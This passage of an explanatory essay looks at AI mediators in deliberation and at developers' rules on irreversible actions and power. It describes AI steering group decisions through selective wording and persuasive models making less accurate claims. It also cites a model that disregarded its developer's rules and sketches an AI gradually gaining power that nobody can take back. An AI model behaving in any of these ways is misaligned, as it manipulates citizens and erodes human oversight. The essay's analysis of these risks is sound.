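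AI helps most with the reading involved in deliberation. Suppose 100,000 citizens each write a statement about the health service that takes ten minutes to read. One official would need more than eight working years to read them all, while an AI could summarise them within hours. But someone who learns from the summary that people in the next valley fear losing their ambulance still needs time to think about it, and perhaps to argue about it with family, before changing their mind. Even if AI made parliament ten times faster, a system that worked fifty times faster than people, like the company in the slow chief executive example, would still be five times as fast as parliament.

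### Does the helper also steer?

An AI that writes a group's shared statement can influence the result without saying anything false. Suppose 70% of voters would accept either of two statements about maternity care. The first, that every town should have a ward within an hour's drive, keeps the rural wards open. The second, that every mother should have a place in a fully staffed ward, allows the ministry to close those wards. If the AI shows voters only one statement, its choice of wording settles the policy, even though the voters sincerely endorse the result.

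The Habermas Machine's stated rule for such choices is to pick the statement it predicts the members will prefer. This rule favours agreement, but sometimes a group needs to find out how deeply it disagrees, and a vague statement that everyone can accept may hide the decision that matters.

A less scrupulous system could do much more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. The training and prompting methods that made the models considerably more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models had instructions to persuade, which a mediator would not have. But the company that supplies a parliament's mediator could change its instructions, and members might not notice.

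Researchers could test for steering by dividing citizens at random into many groups, giving the groups AI mediators from different developers, and comparing the groups' decisions. If one developer's groups reliably favoured closing small hospitals more often than the others did, its mediator would be influencing the outcome. The test would miss a bias that all the AI mediators shared, so some groups should have human mediators or none. A parliament could also publish the drafts that the AI discarded and let any member put one to a vote.

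A benevolent AI would not try to mislead anyone, but it would still have to choose what to summarise first and which compromise to suggest. It might choose so well that people end up with better-considered views than they would have reached alone. Relying on its help would be safer if people used it to understand a question and kept some debates free of AI.

### What developers tell their models

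AI companies have begun to write down how their models should treat irreversible actions and lasting power. In a new constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to be especially careful with destructive actions when working on their own, because stopping to ask a human is generally most worth the delay just before such an action. This is close to the result in the off-switch game, where the gain from asking grows with the harm a mistake would do.

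The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, or to help disempower most of humanity. In the same document, Anthropic writes that it expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust grows. It regards giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back as a much larger step, and wants to avoid that for now wherever possible.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 tell models to stay within the scope users have agreed to, keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and check with the user when an action might be unwelcome. OpenAI also states that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it will not allow its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

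The July incident shows that a model may not follow its developer's written rules. Even a well-meaning AI that followed every one of these rules could take part in a gradual loss of control. The rules about side effects apply to particular actions and direct the model to ask the user or operator, who may be a minister with little time to consider the request. An AI could redesign the payment rules, then the staffing plans, then the drug contracts, asking for and receiving permission each time.

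Anthropic comes closer to the problem in its passage on irrevocable power, where it warns that people might grant such power by accident. But it can apply that warning only when somebody recognises that a decision is being made. If a ministry keeps renewing its contract for an AI system over ten years and lets its planners retire, the AI may end up with power that nobody can take back, even though no official chose to give it that power.
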